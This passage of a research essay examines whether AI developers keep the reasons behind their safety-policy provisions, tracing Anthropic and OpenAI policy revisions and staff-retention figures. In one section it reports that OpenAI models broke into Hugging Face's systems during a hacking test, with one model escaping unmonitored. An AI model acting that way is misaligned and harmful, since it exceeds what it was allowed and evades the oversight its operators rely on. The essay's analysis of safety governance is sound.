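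This is narrower than the 2023 promise, which also covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he wants to slow down and has taken some unilateral steps that he hopes to formalize. The reason for the rule outlasted the rule itself, which is the reverse of the pattern Levitt and March described.

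### Defining the next level in advance

Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. This was presumably meant to stop the company from designing a test after seeing the model that had to pass it.

Version 2.1 removed this promise in March 2025. Anthropic explained in the changelog that keeping it would add unnecessary complexity, because dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into discrete levels. The company said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

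This objection to levels is sensible but doesn't address timing. Anthropic could have abolished the levels and still promised to define each new test before training the model that might fail it. The replacement doesn't require Anthropic to look again until it upgrades its safeguards, and by then the model may already exist.

In version 3.4, Anthropic explains more directly that it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which tests or safeguards it will need. If that was also the real difficulty in 2025, the explanation at the time left out the most important part, though the company may have learned it only later.

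Anthropic also keeps a web page that lists every update. Its entry for version 2.1 describes minor updates and mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. The page offers redlines (copies with every change marked) for four of the seven revisions up to version 3.3, but not for version 2.1.

The changelog gives a reason for dropping the promise, so Anthropic had not forgotten it. A reader who had only that web page might reasonably suspect that it had. Any other deletion that seems unexplained may also have an explanation somewhere the reader hasn't looked.

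A published explanation doesn't prove that the company remembered the reason all along. Someone may have found it in a file shortly before publication, or worked out a plausible one from the policy's text.

### A threshold that kept changing

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It gave two reasons: such models could speed up progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate new risks, and they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

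The threshold then changed four times in 21 months. Anthropic first split it into one threshold for automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if AI advances by a factor of nine in a normal year, doubling the pace would mean a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

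Version 3.4 then addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to a factor of three a year without AI, but AI keeps it at nine. AI has then doubled the pace, fitting two years of unaided progress into one, although the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate.

This fits the first of the 2024 reasons fairly well. If evaluators can keep up with a factor of nine this year, they can probably do so next year. It fits the second less well, since AI that makes up for such a large slowdown is already doing a great deal of research. The policy covers some of this gap with a separate condition, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

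In the changelog, Anthropic says some of these edits make the threshold better reflect its "underlying intent". Somebody therefore had an intent in mind apart from the wording and changed the wording to match it. This is better evidence of memory than a threshold that never changes, because staff could leave a threshold alone without understanding it.

### Numbers that were placeholders

Anthropic later recorded that some of its original rules had weak reasons. The first version of its policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 Anthropic replaced this requirement with a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It explained that it had wanted "to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats.

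The threshold was a placeholder, like the forty hours of outside testing in the invented provision. Anthropic also withdrew a requirement for a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next threshold, because the science of testing was too immature for anyone to know how large the margin should be.

In Version 2.2, for example, Anthropic justified a change by referring to the danger itself. Its security standard already did not cover the most sophisticated insiders working for foreign states, and the company extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get that access through a method of bypassing the model's safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

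A reader can disagree with this argument, since one thief could publish a stolen model for anyone to use. But Anthropic has stated the argument clearly enough for a later employee to notice the problem and reopen the question.

### Four admitted lapses

When it released version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four instances in which it had not fully met the requirements:

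- it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline;
- it replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading the policy required;
- some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times or asking it to reason step by step;
- the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

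Anthropic blamed ambiguous wording, the limits of its testing methods and poor tracking of compliance. It did not list lost knowledge as a cause. It said the delay had given teams time to improve the tests, and it judged that all four instances posed minimal risk.

The missing techniques come closest to a loss of know-how. They were basic, so somebody at Anthropic surely knew about them, but some tests didn't use them. Still, haste could explain the omission as easily as forgetting could.

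The review is also a weak test of long-term memory, since the policy was only a year old and the company was still fairly small. More importantly, a company can only admit to lapses it notices, and staff who have forgotten why a test exists may not notice any.

Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the testing interval from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The original interval was probably meant to catch models that become more capable after their initial training, and Anthropic's explanation leaves out why testing for a danger that might appear within three months could now wait for six. Better tests might make up for the longer interval, but Anthropic would need to show this.

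### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a danger, and its definition of the highest level, Critical, shows why. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would reach that level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. It said that persuasion didn't meet the framework's specific definition of severe harm, and that it would instead rely on its terms of service, restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations (Fortune, 2025).

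thezvi finds this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but doesn't think that relieves OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI's explanation makes sense for ordinary propaganda, which a company can limit by monitoring its customers. But a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be a severe harm on most definitions. OpenAI may have concluded that no such model was likely, but that would be a different reason.

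Harmful manipulation later returned as a category in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI says this framework focuses on specific regulatory obligations, so the category may have returned because a regulator required it rather than because OpenAI changed its mind. As with mine safety, an outside rule can keep a precaution in place even if the company forgets the reason for it.

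The same 2025 revision changed OpenAI's release rules. According to Fortune, OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk. It would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Anthropic made a related argument about competitors ten months later.

### Rules written after the 2026 incidents

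In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The lack of monitoring may have been a gap in OpenAI's rules rather than a failure to follow one.

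The next month, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some training while it strengthened its controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for stronger safeguards.

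OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on isolated test environments alone. The company also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

If somebody at OpenAI later wants to save that 20%, they can look up a specific incident. The accident research suggests that having such an incident helps people remember a precaution, at least for a few years. However, the incident explains why OpenAI monitors its models, not why it chose this method over one that uses fewer resources.

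OpenAI may eventually keep better records of such choices. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. A safety case would record the reasoning when the company makes a decision, instead of only when somebody changes the rule, as a changelog often does.

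### What the rules say about keeping reasons

Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction since 2024, when it replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. Writing a new argument for each model requires someone to think about the danger every time. But the argument can also change from one model to the next without anybody noticing, while a change to a fixed number is easier to notice.

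A footnote in version 3.4 shows how easily this could happen. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace a scarce expert whom a team would otherwise need. The footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". This fixed comparison prevents the mistake of comparing each model only with the one before. But the footnote doesn't explain why it uses 2023, so an editor in 2029 might change the year to 2028 as routine maintenance.

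The policy wouldn't require that editor to give a reason. Under its governance rules, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company records the differences in a changelog. The entries often explain the differences anyway. The entry for version 3.0, the largest change so far, is two sentences and a link to a separate post that gives the reasons.

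Anthropic keeps a fuller record of its safety goals, which it now publishes separately from the policy. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of goals it has completed or changed. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the outside researchers it rewards for doing so. The archive gives the original target date, the danger behind the goal, how confident the company was of success and when it finished. A later employee could learn much more from this than from a list of differences.

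Secrecy limits how widely a company can share the reasoning behind its safety policies. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped giving complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. It cited its growth as one reason for restricting highly sensitive information. The change makes leaks less likely, but fewer people will have read the full argument when somebody next proposes to change a rule.

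## What the research predicts for the reasoning behind AI safety policies

Any estimate of how long AI developers remember the reasons for their safety policies has to be inferred from studies of other organizations and incomplete data on the developers' own staff. Some of the inputs are guesses, but the calculation is still useful because it shows which guesses greatly affect the result.

The reason for a provision matters when somebody proposes to change the provision, waive it, or apply it to a new kind of model. The quantity to estimate is therefore the chance that the people deciding know the original reason or can find it out.

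### Why production rates don't transfer

One shortcut would be to apply a persistence rate from the production studies to policy reasoning. The table shows how much know-how would remain after two years without new experience at three monthly rates.

| Monthly λ | Where it comes from | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Liberty ships, original estimate | 0.1% |
| 0.96 | Lockheed L-1011 | 38% |
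| 1 | No forgetting, which Thompson's later work on the Liberty ships could not rule out | 100% |

The highest and lowest figures come from the same wartime shipbuilding programme, so a developer can't narrow the range by picking the industry most like its own.

Even a precise rate of forgetting would be of little use here, because labour hours don't measure whether people know the reasons for what they do. Teams also lose reasons differently from skills, because one person who remembers a reason can tell everyone else. If three people on a policy team remember a reason, the team may still have it after two of them leave, then lose it completely when the third leaves.

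### How many of today's staff were there

A simple calculation gives the share of a developer's present staff who were there two years ago:

share present two years earlier = two-year retention ÷ headcount growth factor

If a company had 100 employees two years ago and 67 of them are among its 388 employees today, then 17% of its current staff (67 ÷ 388) were there two years ago. The table gives this share for three developers, using SignalFire's retention figures and the growth rates in Nolan's 2026 article. The last column shows what the share would be if nobody had left.

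| Developer | Two-year retention | Growth over two years | Share present two years earlier | Share if nobody had left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67% | 3.9 times | 17% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 6.4 times | 13% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.6 times | 48% | 62% |

Hiring has lowered the share more than departures have at all three developers. OpenAI's share is 17%. It would be 26% if nobody had resigned, and 67% if the company had hired only to replace people who left. Anthropic retains its staff best but has the lowest share because it has hired so many people.

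The calculation assumes that the retention and growth figures describe the same people over the same years, which they don't. SignalFire's figures stop in 2024, and policy staff may have grown much more slowly than the researchers and engineers the growth rates cover. If each company had only doubled its policy staff in two years, the shares would be 34% at OpenAI, 40% at Anthropic and 39% at DeepMind, and Anthropic would move from last place to first.

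The estimates seem about right for the workforce as a whole. If Anthropic grew at the pace shown in its listing documents and retained staff at the same rate, 11% of its staff would have been there two years earlier, close to the 13% in the table.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, described himself after three and a half years as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The same calculation suggests that only about 5% of OpenAI's staff had been there as long as he had, which roughly fits his description.

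The dilution will probably continue. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report described in Financial Express' *Amid Anthropic rivalry, OpenAI to go against layoff boom*. If it reaches that size, at least 44% of its staff will have joined since the report. Many of them will work in product development or sales and may never need to read the safety policy.

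A low share makes it harder for knowledge to spread through ordinary conversation, though it doesn't mean that the company has forgotten anything. At a share of 13%, each person who was at Anthropic two years ago has about seven newer colleagues to tell, compared with about five at OpenAI and about one at DeepMind. Someone who joins a small team at Anthropic may find that nobody on it saw the previous version of the policy being written.

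### Whether any of the drafters remain

To find out why a threshold is where it is, an employee needs to reach one person who helped to set it. If r is the chance that any one drafter is still at the company, the chance that this person has left is 1 − r. If the drafters leave independently of one another, the chance that all k of them have left is (1 − r)^k. So the chance that at least one remains is:

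1 − (1 − r)^k

At OpenAI's retention rate, r is 0.67 after two years. With three drafters, the chance that all have left is 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one remains is 96%. The next table extends this to six years, assuming that people keep leaving at the same rate.

| Number of drafters | After two years | After four years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 45% | 30% |
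| Three | 96% | 83% | 66% |
| Five | Over 99% | 95% | 83% |

If a policy had one drafter, there is an even chance after about three and a half years that nobody is left to ask about its reasoning. With three drafters, it takes almost eight years for the chance to get that high.

DeepMind's AlphaFold2 paper provides a check on the assumption that staff leave at a steady rate. About five years after publication, 55% of its named authors were still at the company. If staff kept leaving at the rate implied by DeepMind's two-year retention of 78%, 54% would remain after five years. The close match is partly luck, and scientists who worked on proteins may not resemble people who write safety policies, but it suggests SignalFire's figures are not wildly wrong over longer periods.

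A drafter who stays may forget the details, or nobody may think to ask her. Suppose, as a guess, that each drafter who stays has a 50% chance of both remembering the reason and being asked. With three drafters, this assumption lowers the chance that the reason reaches the people revising the rule from 96% to 71% after two years, and from 83% to 53% after four.

### When a whole team goes at once

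The formula also assumes that drafters leave independently of one another. This is its weakest assumption, because colleagues often leave for the same reason or follow each other to a new employer. Nolan reports that John Jumper, an AlphaFold2 author, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026 and that two of his co-authors, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed shortly afterwards. The AlphaFold2 authors left at about the expected average rate, but their departures were clustered.

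OpenAI has had several such clusters. Its two Superalignment leaders resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August, all from the group working on the safety of future, more capable systems. Tech Brew (2026) relayed a report in February that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, created in 2024.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, accusing them of passing on confidential information, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the researchers write that Tomek Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and Jasmine Wang had co-led its work on safety cases. OpenAI therefore lost both someone who knew the reasons behind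 its strategy and someone whose job was to get such reasons written down.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one in five chance that something breaks up the drafters' team and puts all of them out of reach. With three drafters, the chance that at least one remains after two years falls from 96% to 62%, and the chance after four years falls from 83% to 34%. The chance that nobody remains reaches 50% after a little under three years, instead of almost eight. Extra drafters no longer help much because the same event removes all of them, so having five would raise the four-year figure only to 39%.

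A rate of one in five may be too high for a typical team, since the press reports on teams that break up and ignores those that last. Counting every break-up as a total loss is also pessimistic, because after the Preparedness reorganization that Constantin described, anyone who knew whom to ask could still have asked. But even a much lower rate would undo most of the benefit of having several drafters. A rationale that three people know has what programmers call a truck factor of three, meaning that it is lost only if all three leave, but a single break-up can remove all three at once.

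### What a written reason adds

A written explanation doesn't resign, but it helps only if the people who revise the rule find it and read it. The chance that the reason reaches them from either source is:

1 − (1 − P) × (1 − D)

P is the chance that a later editor learns the reasoning from a person, and D is the chance that they read it in a document. For three drafters after four years, P is the 53% given above. If the only record is a memo in a shared folder that the editor has a one in five chance of finding, the total chance of learning the reasoning rises to 63%. If the company prints the explanation directly under the rule, and nine in ten editors read it, the total rises to 95%.

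These values of D are guesses, and P and D may not be independent, since a reorganization can separate the drafters and leave their files without an owner at the same time. Still, moving the explanation to where editors will see it helps more here than any realistic improvement in retention. If every drafter stayed all four years but had only a 50% chance of remembering and being asked, the figure without documents would be 88%.

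Published policies probably contain less of this reasoning than they could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published safety policies against criteria for good risk management. The median score was 18% overall, 16% for identifying risks and 17% for analysing them. Those two parts are where readers would expect to find what danger a rule addresses and how bad it might be. However, the scores measure the quality of the risk management, so a developer could explain a weak rule clearly and still score badly.

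Safety cases would leave a better record. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) presents one as a diagram that connects the overall goal to smaller goals and the evidence for each. For the invented virus provision, the overall goal might be to limit how many people could attempt an attack, and the comparison with a search engine would appear below it as one way to check that limit. An editor who wanted to compare each model with the previous one would see which goal the new comparison had to serve. But a diagram of what supports a decision wouldn't necessarily include the options the drafters rejected, such as the threshold of three.

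Written records will matter even more if AI agents take over some of this work. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), a paper about months-long software projects that people develop with AI models, compares an agent to a developer who is replaced at every "compaction". In a compaction, the system condenses the agent's record of its earlier work to make room for more. An agent that ran the virus test for a year might go through many compactions. If one summary kept the number two but left out the pilot, every later stage of the work would start without the reason for that number.

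### What regular use keeps alive

Staff practice some provisions often. By February 2026, according to Tech Brew, OpenAI had shipped more than 20 model updates in a year, and Anthropic had released five major models. If only major releases require the full virus test, a team at a company like Anthropic would still run it about every ten weeks, which is too often for anyone to forget the steps.

A team may run a test without rehearsing the reason behind it. If novices with a new model score 1.1 times as high as the comparison group, the team records a pass without discussing the threshold. If they score 1.9 times as high, somebody will probably ask why the company set the threshold at two and whether the difference could be due to chance. So a provision that sometimes produces close results should keep its rationale for longer than one that models pass easily, even if the team tests both equally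 often. None of the studies of forgetting has examined this, but it follows from Levitt and March's point that people recall most easily what they have recently used.

Other provisions are never rehearsed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers' commitments include deleting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while others provide only for pausing development. A developer that has never deleted a model for safety reasons has had no occasion to discuss which copies it would have to destroy or who would give the order.

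### Claims that the knowledge has already gone

Several writers have argued that AI developers are losing their institutional memory. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI and Anthropic, words this most strongly. It claims that when a company dissolves a safety team, its contacts with regulators, internal records of near misses and memory of why it introduced certain safeguards "evaporate".

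The claim about memory is plausible if the team's members leave the company. If they move to other teams, the memory is harder to reach but not lost. Internal records of near misses are the least likely of these things to vanish, since the files belong to the company. They could still become useless, as Pilkington's boxes did, if nobody who remains knows what is in them. Intelligibberish offers no evidence that anyone at OpenAI has looked for a reason and failed to find it.

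*Pathways to AGI* (2026) makes the more general claim that every leading AI company is constantly absorbing new talent while losing significant operational understanding. It bases this on Anthropic's founding group, who left OpenAI after two to four years there. Those lengths of service fit the figures above, since a single OpenAI employee has an even chance of leaving within about three and a half years. But a group leaving together to start a rival is unusual, which makes it hard to generalize to every company, and Anthropic has kept its own seven founders. Operational understanding is also closer to knowing how to run a test than to knowing why its threshold was chosen.

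The letter from the three dismissed researchers contains better evidence, though they weren't writing about organizational memory. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak and colleagues reply that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that they followed the working norms at the time.

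Each side has an interest in its own account, and the dispute is about rules on sharing information, not tests for dangerous models. But if the researchers are even partly right, people were working under rules that existed mainly as shared understandings, and within about three months the company and its employees disagreed about what those understandings had been. If nobody writes down the reasoning behind a safety policy, it could become just as hard to establish in as little time.

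This points to the strongest argument for fast loss, which applies even if nobody leaves. Any reasoning the drafters don't pass on when they hand over the text is immediately lost to everyone else. The survival calculations start too late to capture this loss, because they measure how long the drafters stay, not how much they told others.

### Why the loss might be slow

The best argument against rapid forgetting is that the policies change often. Anthropic's versions have lasted about four months on average. At the company's retention rate, someone who worked on one version has a 96% chance of still being there four months later. If several people work on each version, the company will almost always have someone who can explain the last one. Staff can pass the reasons from version to version, with far more overlap between old and new members than Jacobs and Campbell allowed in their laboratory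 groups.

The document record supports this, since Anthropic usually referred to the original purpose when explaining changes to its best-known commitments. The people who decide on these policies are senior and have often been at a company longer than the average employee, so the 13% and 17% figures exaggerate how inexperienced the decision makers are.

People outside the companies also remember past policies. Critics keep old versions and compare them with new ones. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices and systems, Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI has tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research. An outside evaluator who has followed one provision through five versions might know more about it than most of the developer's staff.

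It isn't clear how much to rely on this. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, so an evaluator may know a reason and be unable to repeat it. Developers are also hiring outside experts. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim lists economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser who have recently joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and suspects that any outsider who can criticize the companies well enough will end up working for one. After such a hire, what the person remembers may stay inside one company, and the public has one fewer independent reader. But few of the people he names seem to have specialized in the details of safety policies.

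Frequent revision doesn't necessarily preserve the reasoning behind every provision. An editor who rewrites one threshold has to think about that threshold, but the requirement for forty hours of outside testing, two pages later, can pass through eight versions without anyone discussing it. The argument that forgetting will be slow is therefore convincing for the provisions that people argue about, but much weaker for the rest.

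### Which reasons should disappear first

The evidence is better for predicting the order in which developers are likely to lose the reasoning behind their safety provisions than for predicting when. The table lists provisions by how soon the reasoning behind them should disappear, soonest first, along with the event most likely to cause each loss.

| | Provision | Likely point of loss | What would count against the prediction |
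|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor numbers with no written reason, such as hours of testing or the size of a safety margin | Handover from the drafters to the people who run the tests | A year later, testers who did not draft the rule can tell which numbers were guesses |
| 2 | Little-known provisions that no model has ever triggered | A reorganization or departure affecting the few people who wrote them | Newer staff explain them as well as they explain the regular tests |
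| 3 | Thresholds in tests that the company runs at every major release | The drafters' team breaks up, or a new kind of model forces a redesign | A team with no original members redesigns the test and keeps its purpose |
| 4 | Rules that followed a real incident | Several quiet years, after most of the witnesses have left | Staff remember equally old rules about imagined dangers just as well |
| 5 | Prominent commitments, and any rule with its reason printed beside it | A complete rewrite that drops the explanation | Staff who work under the rule can't give the reason, although it is in front of them |

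The reasons for the minor numbers are lost first, because they may never get beyond the drafters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policies differ in how often developers test and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, but doesn't examine why. In some cases a developer may have had no better reason than its budget. Losing the reason for a guess does little harm unless later staff can't tell the guesses from the numbers that somebody had tested.

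A developer would be less likely to forget the reasoning behind a provision that no model has triggered if people argued about it in public. For example, Anthropic could still explain its promise to pause when it withdrew it. People don't argue in public about a rule on who may approve the deletion of a model, and if the two people who wrote it are on the same team, one reorganization is enough to lose the reasoning.

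The regular tests come third because the company needs people who understand them well enough to run them, and those people sometimes have reason to ask what the results mean. Resignations like David Robinson's erode that understanding. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had also helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, so he knew both what the rules were for and how the company had applied them. By the drafter calculation, his departure alone should matter little if several of his co-drafters remain, but a great deal if he was the last.

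The position of the rules that followed incidents is based mostly on evidence from coal mines, where extra caution after a death wore off within about five years. In his essay, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, Robinson complains that OpenAI has thrived by finding problems and improving its guardrails in response, and that this approach guarantees periodic failures. If he is right, an unusually large share of OpenAI's rules should come from real events, and its staff should find it easier to remember why those rules exist. They would know less about dangers that have not yet caused a failure, which are the ones a safety policy most needs to anticipate.

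Printed explanations should be the last part of the reasoning to be lost, but only if editors preserve them. A developer could test this prediction with little effort by adding a sentence of explanation to a randomly chosen half of its provisions and asking staff two years later to give the reasons for all of them. If staff explained those provisions no better than the rest, the problem would be whether people read the policy at all, and longer explanations wouldn't help.
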